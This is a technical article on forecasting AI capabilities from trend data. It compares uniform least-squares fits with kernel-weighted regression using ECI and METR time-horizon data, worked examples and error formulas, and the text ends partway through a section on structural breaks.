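# Giving recent models more weight when forecasting AI capabilities: when it helps and when differences between models defeat it

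## Capability trends and the data behind them

Forecasts of artificial intelligence often rest on trend extrapolation. A forecaster plots the scores of past AI models against their release dates or the computation used to train them, fits a line and extends it. In the simplest version, a uniform fit, every model counts equally. Kernel weighting instead makes each model's weight fall smoothly with its age, so that the newest models largely determine the line. Forecasters who use it assume that the relationship is changing and that recent models show its current form. The method can go wrong when models differ for reasons unrelated to time, for example because one developer's models all score above the general trend. No published study appears to have compared kernel-weighted and uniform fits on data from the most capable AI models. The evidence comes from direct tests in other fields and from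 related methods in AI, such as fits that drop every model released before a certain date.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule, separates models only while they score somewhere in the middle. Two models that both get 0%, or both get 100%, look the same however far apart they are. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by putting models and benchmarks on one scale, much as chess ratings can cover both players and puzzles. The research institute Epoch AI maintains the public version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

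score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope fixes how fast the score changes around that point. Two of the benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty of 145.4, yet a model with an ECI of 150 should score about 59% on the first and 72% on the second, because ARC-AGI has the steeper slope.

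Epoch AI can't observe C, D or α directly, so it estimates them together from a table of benchmark results. Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to compare models that have no benchmark in common. The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and reports every other score relative to those two, with a 90% interval. The calculation doesn't use release date, compute or developer, so any straight-line trend in ECI scores over time is a finding rather than a product of the method.

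Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists the 59 benchmarks and 264 models in the current fit. The fit uses each model's best result across settings such as thinking effort, and leaves out models from before 2023 because their data are too sparse. Epoch AI refits the whole index as results arrive, and its *FAQ* says a model's score may therefore shift slightly even when nobody has tested it again.

### The time horizon

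METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures capability in units of human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take a person anywhere from a second to about 30 hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks against the clock, and the geometric mean of their successful times became the length of the task. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times. For every model the researchers fitted a curve for the chance of success on a task of length t:

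chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

A model's time horizon, h, is the human completion time t at which the model has a 50% chance of success. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) put GPT-4's horizon at about four minutes in their reanalysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. The horizon measures how hard a task the model can manage, based on how long the task takes people, not how long the model can run unattended. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

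Horizons range from seconds or less for the oldest models to many hours for the newest. On a linear scale, the early models would all sit near the bottom of the chart, and the last two or three points would determine any fitted line. On a logarithmic scale, each doubling takes up the same distance, so growth with a constant doubling time becomes a straight line. If log₂ h rises by b each year, the doubling time is 1/b years. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also offers some empirical support for the logarithmic scale, since an exponential curve fits its horizons for models from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic one.

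But equal distances on that scale don't necessarily represent equal gains in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian re-estimated how hard METR's tasks are for AI and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are factors of ten. Estimates of a model's horizon are also imprecise. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, it estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. METR had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

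Much of this error is common to all models, because they all face the same tasks. If the suite's tasks are easy for their length, every horizon comes out too long, but the slope hardly changes. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people moves horizons by a factor of 2.3, while doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variant. An error confined to the long tasks would be worse for a forecaster, because it would change the slope at the recent end of the trend. METR revised the measure again in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks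 that should take people far longer than those in the original suite.

METR's curve uses log h where Epoch AI's uses C, so the logarithm of the horizon and the ECI are both positions along an S-shaped success curve. Ho and colleagues could predict one from the other fairly well, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be perfect prediction). When the index launched, about 5 ECI points corresponded to one doubling of the horizon. The two measures are not independent evidence, however, because METR's time horizons are now among the 59 benchmarks used to calculate the ECI.

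### Training compute and release date

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer spends on training a model. The amounts differ by many powers of ten, so forecasters again take logarithms. Ho and colleagues write

C = k log F + b

where F is training compute, k is the gain in capability for each unit of log compute, and b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. With k and b fixed, ten times the compute always buys the same number of points. In practice b rises over time as methods improve, which is one reason why a line fitted across several years of models can mislead.

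Compute figures are often missing for the models a forecaster cares about most. If a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of its training data, outsiders can make a fair estimate of compute. Otherwise they have to work from the number of chips, how long the chips ran and how efficiently, each of which may itself be a guess. In the discussion under Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the institute describes compute data as much more limited for closed models, "especially for recent models". In Epoch AI's comparison of open and closed models, the compute column is blank for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which Google released in May 2026. Any method that gives more weight to recent models will therefore rely more on the part of the compute record with the most gaps and guesses.

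Release dates are available for every model and need little estimation, though there are small oddities. Kwa and colleagues could no longer get access to the original GPT-3, so they tested a later substitute and plotted it at GPT-3's date. Epoch AI lists a version of GPT-4 Turbo labelled "Nov 2023" under January 2024. The larger drawback is that a trend line against time combines the effects of more compute, better algorithms and better data, and extrapolates them together without showing how much each contributed.

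### Fitting a line and extending it

The usual way to draw the line is ordinary least squares. Let x be the date (or log compute) of each model and y its score. For any candidate line y = a + bx, each model has a residual, its actual score minus the height of the line at its x. Least squares picks the a and b that make the sum of the squared residuals as small as possible. The solution is

b = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)²  and  a = ȳ − b x̄

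where x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all models. Each model enters each sum once, which is what makes the fit uniform. Equal weight does not mean equal influence, since a model far from the average date has a large (x − x̄) and so pulls harder on the slope than one near the middle.

Epoch AI fitted such a line to thirteen reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Each set a record among reasoning models between September 2024 and June 2026. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.71, which is 1.58 above the line's value of 160.13 at its release. The first model in the series, o1-mini, scored 0.66 below the line. Extended to 1 January 2027, the line reaches 169.95, with a 90% interval from 166.23 to 176.37 for the next record-setting model. That interval accounts for error in the scores and scatter around the line, but not for a possible imminent change in the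 line itself.

### Which models enter the data

A forecaster has to decide whether to use every release or only frontier models, those that scored higher at release than every earlier model. The two choices give very different results. Across all releases, the date alone is a poor predictor of a model's capability, because developers regularly release small, cheap models alongside large ones. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, for example, GPT-5.5 Instant has an ECI of 143.56, although it came out twelve days after GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.71.

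Frontier selection suits a question about the best available AI, and most trend lines use it, but it leaves few data points. Only eighteen models in Epoch AI's data qualify from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It also favours models whose measured scores are too high by chance, because they are more likely to count as records. GPT-5 Pro qualifies with 150.29 against GPT-5's 150.00, although its 90% interval runs from 148.88 to 152.47. In METR's data, staff also select models earlier, when they decide what to test. METR warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models, and it re-measured only 14 of 33 models on the enlarged suite, in part because some of the others had been far from the frontier.

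Thirteen of the eighteen frontier models come from OpenAI. The formulas above treat them as thirteen separate pieces of evidence about the trend, which overstates how much information they provide. Models in one family share a developer, a base model or a training recipe, so they tend to deviate from the general trend in the same direction. Ho and colleagues found such shared deviations in benchmark scores. Anthropic's Claude models tended to do better than their overall capability predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, and Google's Gemini models showed the reverse. If the residuals of n related models all have correlation ρ with one another, their average is only as precise as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) unrelated models. On 9 July 2026 OpenAI released three versions of GPT-5.6, called Sol, Terra and Luna. If their residuals had a correlation of 0.8, a figure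 chosen only for illustration, the three would count as about 1.15 unrelated models.

### Testing a forecasting rule on the past

A line can fit old data closely and still forecast badly, so a forecasting rule should be tested on models that were not used to fit it. Ho and colleagues ran one such test with a single cutoff at the start of September 2024, and found that the line would have slightly underestimated capabilities in the following year. They chose that date as a hard case because it fell just before the first reasoning models. By chance, a single cutoff can make a rule look better or worse than it is. In a rolling-origin test, the forecaster fits the rule to data up to a past date, forecasts what came next, records the error, then moves the date forward and repeats the process.

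Epoch AI's published scores allow a small example with three cutoff dates. At each cutoff, two rules forecast the ECI of the last frontier model released in the following six months, taking its release date as given. The first rule fits a line to all frontier models since GPT-4, weighting them equally. The second does the same but drops models released before September 2024. This second rule is a recent-only window with a hard edge, which is related to kernel weighting but not a form of it.

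| Data up to | Model to forecast | Actual ECI | Forecast from all frontier models since March 2023 | Forecast from frontier models since September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.07 | 151.64 (10 models) | 155.48 (5 models) |
| 30 September 2025 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.55 | 155.26 (11 models) | 158.35 (6 models) |
| 31 December 2025 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.48 | 159.53 (14 models) | 160.68 (9 models) |

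The first rule's forecasts were all too low, by 3.2 points on average, while the second rule's missed by an average of 0.8 points. This is weaker evidence for giving recent models more weight than the averages suggest. Choosing September 2024 as the starting point relies on knowing in hindsight that reasoning models arrived then, and the three forecasts use overlapping data, so together they provide little more evidence than one. The test also uses scores as of September 2026, which later results helped to set. A strict test would use the scores as they stood at each cutoff. By the third forecast, the second rule's recent-only line was also 1.8 points too low.

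The example does show how much a fit can depend on one old model. In the last of the fits to all frontier models, GPT-4's date is so far from the average that it alone supplies 38% of the sum Σ(x − x̄)², on which the slope depends. Dropping GPT-4 would leave a shorter record, most of it from one company. Keeping it at full weight means that a model from March 2023 counts as much as one from 2026 in a forecast for 2027.

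## Kernel-weighted regression step by step

Dropping GPT-4 from a fit and counting it in full are two extremes, and kernel weighting covers the range between them. A forecaster working at date T gives each past model a weight

w_i = K((T − t_i) / h)

where t_i is the model's release date, T − t_i is its age and h is the bandwidth. The kernel K is a function that is largest at zero and falls, or at least never rises, as age increases. The bandwidth is the unit in which the kernel measures age. Halving it has the same effect on the weights as doubling the age of every model.

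### The weighted fit

The forecaster then chooses the level a and slope b that minimise

Σ w_i (y_i − a − b x_i)²

The solution has the same form as ordinary least squares, with a weight attached to every term:

b = Σ w_i (x_i − x̄_w)(y_i − ȳ_w) / Σ w_i (x_i − x̄_w)²  and  a = ȳ_w − b x̄_w

Here x̄_w = Σ w_i x_i / Σ w_i and ȳ_w = Σ w_i y_i / Σ w_i are weighted averages. If all the weights are equal, the result is the uniform fit. Only the ratios between weights matter, so multiplying them all by ten doesn't change the line. The predictor x can be release date or log compute, but the weight depends on release date in both cases. At least two models with different values of x need positive weights, or many lines will fit equally well.

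Statisticians call this calculation local regression. Hastie and Loader (1993), in *Local Regression*, describe the usual version, which repeats the weighted fit at many points to trace out a curve. A forecaster needs only the fit at the latest date and extends that line. The weights must also be one-sided, because there are no observations after that date. *A Tutorial on Estimating Time-Varying Vector Autoregressive Models* (2017) instead estimates how relationships changed during a completed series, so its weights fall away both before and after the date of interest. Both uses assume local stationarity, meaning that observations close together in time follow nearly the same relationship.

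### A worked example

Suppose six models, one released in each period from 0 to 5, score 0, 3, 6, 9, 16 and 23. Scores rise by 3 a period up to period 3 and by 7 a period after that. If the new pace holds, the model released in period 6 will score 30.

With uniform weights, the average period is 2.5 and the average score is 9.5. The slope is 78.5 / 17.5 = 4.49, which is between the old pace and the new one. The forecast is 9.5 + 4.49 × 3.5 = 25.2, which is 4.8 points too low.

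If the weight halves with each period of age, the weights from oldest to newest can be 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, since only their ratios matter. They add up to 63. The weighted average period rises to 258 / 63 = 4.10 and the weighted average score to 1,094 / 63 = 17.37. The slope becomes 493.8 / 89.4 = 5.52, and the forecast is 17.37 + 5.52 × 1.90 = 27.9. The error falls from 4.8 points to 2.1. Some error remains because the three oldest models still have a ninth of the total weight and are far from the weighted average period, so they have a large effect on the slope.

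Short bandwidths look better in this example than they would with noisy scores. A forecast from a fitted line is a sum of the past scores, each multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the dates and weights. In the uniform fit, the newest score has a coefficient of 0.67, so if the newest model had scored one point higher by luck, the forecast would rise by 0.67 points. With the halving weights, the coefficient is 1.12, so the forecast would rise by more than the error. Frontier selection makes the newest score more likely to be too high.

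### Kernel shapes

Writing u for age divided by bandwidth, four common kernels are:

- uniform window: K(u) = 1 if u is below 1, and 0 otherwise
- triangular: K(u) = 1 − u if u is below 1, and 0 otherwise
- Gaussian: K(u) = e^(−u²/2)
- exponential: K(u) = e^(−u)

A fifth, the Epanechnikov kernel, uses 1 − u² inside the bandwidth. Definitions vary a little between papers. *Boosting High Dimensional Predictive Regressions with Time Varying Parameters* (2019), which forecasts with one-sided kernels, describes the Gaussian as keeping the whole sample, with weights that decrease smoothly for more distant observations. The formulas in *Analyzing the Stationarity Process in Software Effort Estimation Datasets* (Bosu, MacDonell and Whigham, 2020) cut off even the Gaussian at one bandwidth, where its weight is still 0.61.

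The same bandwidth therefore discounts older models at different rates under different kernels. With h set to one year, a model's weight falls to half at six months under the triangular kernel, at about eight months under the exponential and at about fourteen months under the Gaussian. Kernels are easier to compare by the age at which the weight reaches one half. For the exponential kernel this age is the half-life, H, because the weight halves again after every further H. Luxenberg and Boyd (2024), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Models*, write it as H = −log 2 / log β, where β is the factor that multiplies the weight each period. They trace exponential weights in statistics to 1956, when Brown introduced them to forecast demand, and the extension to linear regression to 1971.

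Applied to the six scores above, the kernels give these results. The true value for period 6 is 30.

| Weighting | Weights at ages 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Effective sample size | Slope | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform fit | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 6.0 | 4.49 | 25.2 |
| Uniform window, last four models | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 4.0 | 5.80 | 28.0 |
| Triangular, half weight at age 2 | 1, 0.75, 0.50, 0.25, 0, 0 | 3.3 | 6.20 | 28.8 |
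| Gaussian, half weight at age 2 | 1, 0.84, 0.50, 0.21, 0.06, 0.01 | 3.4 | 5.80 | 28.1 |
| Exponential, half-life 2 | 1, 0.71, 0.50, 0.35, 0.25, 0.18 | 4.5 | 4.99 | 26.7 |
| Exponential, half-life 1 | 1, 0.50, 0.25, 0.13, 0.06, 0.03 | 2.9 | 5.52 | 27.9 |

The exponential kernel has the longest tail. At a half-life of 2, it still gives the oldest model 18% of the newest model's weight, which keeps the slope below 5. The Gaussian kernel weights recent models more evenly, then falls off quickly. Some of the difference between rows comes from how much weight each kernel gives old data, which the bandwidth could adjust. Bosu and colleagues call the bandwidth more influential than the choice of kernel. As the bandwidth grows, every weight approaches 1 and the fit approaches the uniform one.

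The weighting schemes also differ in what happens to the fitted line when no new models are released. Under exponential weights, the ratio between two models' weights stays the same as time passes, so a refit after three months without a release returns exactly the same line. Under the triangular or Gaussian kernel, the ratios change as the models age, so the line shifts slightly even without new data. Under a uniform window, the line shifts abruptly when a model passes the edge. Nau (2014), in *Forecasting with moving averages*, criticizes moving averages for the same reason, because a value that had as much weight as any other suddenly has none. For AI trends, the shift could be large if the model that drops out is as influential as GPT-4.

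Forecasters can also combine kernel shapes. *Mortality Forecasting as a Flow Field in Tucker Decomposition Space* (2026) uses an exponential kernel with a hard limit. In its illustration, data from 20 years before the forecast get half weight, data from 40 years before get a quarter, and anything older gets none. Without the weights, Sweden in 1860 would count as much as Japan in 2010, and the method would keep projecting the fast gains of the mid-20th century.

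### Effective sample size

The effective sample size puts a number on how much data the weights leave in use. It is

n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

For the weights 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, n_eff is 63² / 1,365 = 2.9, so a weighted average of six models with these weights is about as precise as an equal average of three. If the scores have independent errors with the same variance σ², an equal average of n scores has variance σ²/n, and a weighted average has variance σ² Σ w_i² / (Σ w_i)². Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the formula for n_eff.

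*Online Bootstrap Inference for the Trend of Nonstationary Time Series* (2026) derives a limit on n_eff for exponential weights, and notes that people often credit the formula for n_eff to the statistician Kish. If the newest observation receives a share η of the total weight, n_eff settles at about (2 − η)/η as the record grows. Weights that halve each period have η = 0.5 and a limit of 3. With the bandwidth fixed at that rate, six models already give an n_eff of 2.9, so extending the record to six hundred would add almost nothing.

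Epoch AI's record has eighteen frontier models over 39 months. If they had arrived at even intervals, a half-life of six months would give an effective sample size of about 8, and a half-life of three months about 4. Even these figures are too high, because the formula assumes independent errors with equal variance, and models from the same family break the assumption of independence. *Online Bootstrap Inference for the Trend of Nonstationary Time Series* also warns that the reasoning becomes "murkier" when variances and covariances change over time.

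Effective sample size describes the precision of an average, but a forecast from a line also depends on the slope. Suppose each score in the worked example had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The standard error of the forecast for period 6 would be 1.9 points under the uniform fit and 2.3 under the halving weights. That is an increase of about 25%, whereas the drop in effective sample size from 6 to 2.9 would suggest 44%. The increase is smaller because the weighted line's centre, at period 4.10, is closer to period 6 than the uniform line's centre is. Forecasters should calculate this error directly. Regression software normally treats a heavily weighted score as more precise, so the standard errors it prints are wrong when the weights express relevance.

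### Why a weighted average lags and a weighted line does not

A simpler way to favour recent models would be to average their scores, with more weight on the newest, and use the average as the forecast. On a rising trend that forecast is always too low. Suppose scores follow an exact line, y = a + bt. Their weighted average is a + b t̄_w, where t̄_w is the weighted average release date. The true value at the forecast date s is a + bs. The shortfall is

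b (s − t̄_w)

or the slope multiplied by the average age of the data, measured from the forecast date. For the halving weights and scores that rise steadily by 3 a period, the average comes to 12.3 at period 6, when the true value is 18.

According to Nau, an equal average of the last m observations has an average age of (m + 1)/2 periods when it forecasts one period ahead. Exponential weights have an average age of 1/α, where α is the newest observation's share of the total weight, so weights that halve each period lag by two periods. Reasoning models have advanced by 14 ECI points a year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a weighted average whose data are six months old on average would forecast about 7 points too low.

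A weighted line's forecast is the same average plus the missing term, b̂ (s − t̄_w), where b̂ is the line's estimate of the slope b. If the scores lie on a line, b̂ equals b whatever the weights, and the forecast is exact. In the six-score example, the average is 17.4 and the slope term adds 10.5. The forecast is still 2.1 too low because the pace changed and the weights only partly discount the earlier scores.

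The correction adds variance, because the slope is itself an estimate. Hastie and Loader measured both effects on 50 evenly spaced points from the curve y = x², which rises from 0 to 1. Near the two ends of the data, switching from a weighted average to a weighted line cut the squared bias from 0.01126 to 0.00020 but raised the variance from 0.02310 to 0.04127, for noise with a variance of 1. From these figures, the average would have the lower total error only if the noise had a standard deviation above about 0.78, more than three quarters of the curve's rise. AI capability scores are nowhere near that noisy relative to their trend, so the line is the better choice. But Hastie and Loader estimated values at the edge of the data, and a forecast goes past the edge, where the effect of an error in the slope grows with every further month.

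A kernel-weighted line also uses a single bandwidth for both level and slope, though the two may change at different speeds. Holt's linear exponential smoothing, a related method from business forecasting that Nau describes, uses one constant to control how fast the estimated level adapts and another for the trend. Brown's version uses one constant for both, and Nau finds that its trend estimates tend to be unstable because it smooths them too little. A short bandwidth can cause the same problem in a weighted regression, because it keeps the level up to date but leaves too few models to estimate the slope reliably.

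### Weighting by age and by closeness in compute

In most textbook uses of kernel regression, a past case's weight depends on how similar it is to the case being predicted, not on its age. *Pattern Similarity-Based Machine Learning Methods for Mid-Term Load Forecasting* (Dudek and Pełka, 2020) uses similarity weights to predict monthly electricity demand in 35 European countries. The kernel gives most weight to past stretches of demand whose shape resembles the latest stretch, however long ago they occurred.

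If the predictor is the release date, similarity and recency are the same thing, since the models closest to a future date are the newest ones. They separate as soon as the predictor is compute. A forecaster could then use either of two weights:

by age: K((T − t_i) / h)

by compute: K(|log F* − log F_i| / h)

where F* is the training compute of the future model. Suppose F* is 10²⁷ FLOP. A small model that came out last month on 10²⁴ FLOP gets nearly full weight by age and very little by compute. A two-year-old model that used 10²⁶ FLOP gets the opposite treatment.

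The two weights address different errors. Weighting by compute helps if the true relationship is curved, so that the gain from ten times more compute differs between large and small models. But a large old model keeps its influence even if better algorithms have since raised what the same compute can achieve. Weighting by age accounts for that change, but may base a forecast for a very large model on recent small ones. Bosu and colleagues took their method from geographically weighted regression, which gives nearby places more weight, and replaced distance with time since a project finished.

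A forecaster can multiply the two weights. *Mortality Forecasting as a Flow Field in Tucker Decomposition Space* does something close to this. It estimates how fast mortality improves at each level of mortality, using a smoother that gives more weight to data near that level, and also applies the weights by age. But multiplying the weights leaves few data points with much weight. Of eighteen frontier models, few are likely to be both recent and close in compute.

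### Windows and breakpoints as weights of 0 and 1

A fit that leaves out old models is a kernel-weighted fit with an especially crude kernel. Luxenberg and Boyd describe a rolling window as giving the latest observations a weight of one and the rest a weight of zero. Vansteenberghe's (2026) lecture notes, *Quantitative methods in finance*, cover rolling windows and several other ways of tracking a changing relationship, and include a section titled "Every method is a weighting scheme".

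In the worked example, a window of the last three models contains only 9, 16 and 23. Its slope is 7 and its forecast is exactly 30, better than any smooth kernel in the table. Extending the window by one model lowers the forecast to 28.0. The window's hard edge is ideal if the change was sudden and the forecaster knows where it happened. With a smooth kernel, the forecaster doesn't need to know where the change happened, but the fit never completely discards the data from before it.

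A breakpoint fit with two unconnected lines has the same structure. Only the later line produces the forecast, so models before the break have weight 0 in the forecast. However, a breakpoint fit uses the scores to find the break date that gives the best fit, whereas kernel weights depend only on release dates. Some breakpoint methods force the two lines to meet. The older models then still help determine the height at which the second line starts, so weights of 0 and 1 describe the fit only approximately.

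Weights of 0 and 1 can also depend on a model's type instead of its release date. A forecaster who fits one line to reasoning models and another to the rest gives a non-reasoning model weight 0 in the reasoning trend, even if it is new.

### What AI forecasters use in practice

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* describes the standard trend line for METR's time horizons as an ordinary least-squares fit on release date. METR does use unequal weights earlier, when it estimates each model's horizon. Nguyen and Fithian explain that the 228 tasks fall into 79 families, and that the original method reduces the influence of large families because related tasks tend to produce related results. That calculation doesn't use release dates. The least-squares trend doesn't correct for related AI models in a similar way.

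Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the most thorough comparison of trend shapes so far, also uses unweighted least squares. To test whether progress had sped up, it fitted eight shapes to four measures of capability, ranging from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. Each test added later models to the fit without removing earlier ones, so the oldest models kept full weight throughout. One variant of the data weights models indirectly. It converts the record scores to daily values by carrying the best score forward until a new model beats it, so a model that held the record for six months appears about six times as often as one that held it for a month. These weights depend on how long a record stood, not on the model's age.

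Fitting a curve is an alternative to recency weights. It lets the slope at the end of the record differ from the slope at the start while counting all models equally. A quadratic fitted to the six example scores forecasts 31.2 for period 6, an error of 1.2 points, which is smaller than the error from most of the kernels. But it also projects that the acceleration will continue. By period 8, when the true score would be 44, the quadratic gives 51.7 and the line with halving weights gives 38.9. Both forecasts are poor, the quadratic's because it is too high and the line's because it is too low.

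Some projections that weight models equally extend much further into the future. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) extends a trend in METR's data to the end of 2030. It fits an ordinary least-squares line to the ten of 32 models whose names contain "gpt". GPT-2, from February 2019, gets the same weight as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, from November 2025. Selecting models this way also gives each one a weight of 0 or 1, but based on name instead of age.

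AI forecasters who favour recent models usually do so with a cutoff or a break in the trend. *METR time horizons now 10x year* reports that METR published separate trends for models from 2024 onwards and for models from 2025 alone. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* places a break in the ECI trend at April 2024, and *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* tests a line with a break against a single line on METR's series.

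Others adjust by judgement. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* started from the long-run trend, which implied a best time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and raised its median forecast to 24 hours because growth might have become faster. The best measured model at the time had a horizon of about five hours, so the tenfold yearly growth in *METR time horizons now 10x year* would have implied roughly 50 hours. On a logarithmic scale, 24 hours is about a quarter of the way from the long-run figure to the recent one. That is a mild recency weighting, but it has no formula, so nobody could apply it to new data or test it on old data.

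No published forecast of frontier AI capabilities appears to use weights that fall smoothly with a model's age. Methods that let the slope change from one period to the next, such as the Kalman filter, would also favour recent models without a kernel. Smooth weighting is easy to compute and business forecasters have known it for decades, so its absence from AI work does not show that anyone tried it and rejected it.

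## When old models mislead: drift, breaks and jumps

Whether smooth weights would improve a forecast of AI capabilities depends on how the trend has changed. Old models mislead a forecaster when they followed a different trend line from the newest models. The slope may have changed gradually (drift) or suddenly (a break), or the level may have shifted once while the slope stayed the same (a jump). Giving recent models more weight helps against drift and often against a break, but after a jump it can make the forecast worse than weighting all models equally.

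### Nonstationarity and local stationarity

Suppose a model released at time t with predictor value x scores

y = a(t) + b(t) x + ε

where ε is random noise with standard deviation σ. The relationship is stationary if a and b never change, and nonstationary if either does. Statisticians often use the word more broadly and call any series with a trend nonstationary. Scores that rise by 10 points every year follow a stationary relationship in the narrower sense, and the oldest model helps to estimate its slope as much as the newest does. If the predictor is the release date, the line at any moment is the tangent to the trend, with the trend's current height and slope.

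Kernel weighting needs only local stationarity, meaning that the process is approximately stationary over short periods (*Detecting Gradual Changes in Locally Stationary Processes*, 2014). The error of that approximation grows in proportion to the distance in time from the date of interest (Dahlhaus, *Locally Stationary Processes*, 2011).

If a capability score follows the trend a + bt + ct², with t measured in years from today, a model released u years ago lies on average c·u² points off today's line, a + bt. With c = 2, that is 2 points for a model from last year and 18 for one from three years ago. If noise has a standard deviation of 2 points, last year's models are still useful evidence about today's line, but the three-year-old ones are badly misleading.

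Dahlhaus also points out that future observations of a changing process may contain no information about its present structure. His large-sample theory therefore assumes more observations within each stretch of time rather than a longer record. For AI, this means the theory's guarantees improve with more models per year, so a forecaster can't strengthen them just by waiting for a longer record.

### Drift

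Suppose a forecaster fits a least-squares line to the models from the last h years, weighting them equally, with r models released per year at even intervals. If the trend is quadratic, the line has the same slope as the curve at the middle of the window, h/2 years ago. That slope was b − ch. The true slope today is b, so the fitted slope lags it by c·h.

A shorter window reduces the lag but makes the slope noisier. The variance of a fitted slope is σ² divided by the sum of squared distances from the average date. The window holds rh models, and their average squared distance is about h²/12, so the variance is about 12σ²/(r·h³). The mean squared error of the slope is the squared lag plus the variance:

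c²h² + 12σ²/(r·h³)

Setting the derivative with respect to h to zero gives 2c²h = 36σ²/(r·h⁴), and so the best window is

h = (18σ² / (r·c²))^(1/5)

With σ = 2 points and r = 8 models a year, the best window is about 1.2 years if c = 2 and about 2.0 years if c = 0.5. At c = 2, the slope rises by 4 points per year each year. In the table, total error is the root mean squared error, in points per year.

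| Window (years) | Models | Standard error of slope | Lag if c = 2 | Total error if c = 2 | Lag if c = 0.5 | Total error if c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 6.9 | 1.0 | 7.0 | 0.3 | 6.9 |
| 1.0 | 8 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 1.2 | 10 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| 2.0 | 16 | 0.9 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 3.0 | 24 | 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

Even the best window gives a slope that is too low on average, by 2.4 points a year when c = 2. A shorter window would reduce this lag but add too much noise. Halving the window from its best length raises the total error by 83%, more than the 57% from doubling it.

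Because of the fifth root, the best window changes fairly little when its inputs change. Epoch AI's record has about 5.5 frontier models a year instead of eight, and using that rate would lengthen the window for c = 2 only to 1.3 years. Doubling the noise would lengthen it by about a third.

An exponential kernel does almost as well. A similar calculation gives a lag of 4c/θ and a variance of σ²θ³/(4r), where θ is log 2 divided by the half-life. For c = 2 the best half-life is about 2.6 months, with a total error of 3.2 points a year. The half-life has to be that short because the kernel has a long tail.

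Theoretical papers on window length mostly cover predictors that fluctuate around a fixed level, whereas release dates keep advancing. In *Rolling Window Selection for Out-of-Sample Forecasting with Time-Varying Parameters*, Inoue, Jin and Rossi (2014) found that when coefficients change smoothly, the best window length grows as the total number of observations to the power 2/3. If the predictor fluctuates around a fixed level, halving the window doubles the variance of the estimated slope. If the predictor is release date, halving the window also halves the spread of dates, so the variance increases eightfold. Short windows are therefore riskier for trend forecasts than those papers might suggest.

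The formula also assumes that the slope changes smoothly. *Estimating Time-Varying Parameters of Various Smoothness in Linear Models via Kernel Regression* (Nishi, 2024) compares smooth change with a random walk, in which a coefficient moves by small random steps. With n observations, the usual bandwidth for smooth change, as a share of the record, is proportional to n^(−1/5), but for a random walk it should be proportional to n^(−1/2). Ignoring the unknown constants, with 100 observations the bandwidth would be 40% of the record for smooth change and 10% for a random walk.

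### How the error grows with the horizon

Under the same quadratic trend, the line's forecast for s years ahead falls short by

c·s² + c·h·s + c·h²/6

The term c·s² comes from the trend bending after the forecast date, which a straight line would miss even if its current slope were exactly right. The middle term is the slope's lag multiplied by the horizon, and the last term is how far the line already lags today's level.

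For c = 2 and a window of 1.2 years, the average shortfall is 2.2 points at six months, 4.9 at one year and 13.3 at two years. A three-year window gives shortfalls of 6.5, 11.0 and 23.0. At longer horizons, the shorter window's advantage grows in points but shrinks as a share of the longer window's shortfall. Its forecasts are also noisier, with a standard error of 4.9 points at two years against 1.7 for the longer window. If the trend were straight, the shorter window would add this noise without any benefit.

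### Breaks

After a sudden change, dropping all the earlier data does not always give the best forecast. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006) showed in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* that keeping some of it can lower the expected squared error, because the reduction in variance may outweigh the bias.

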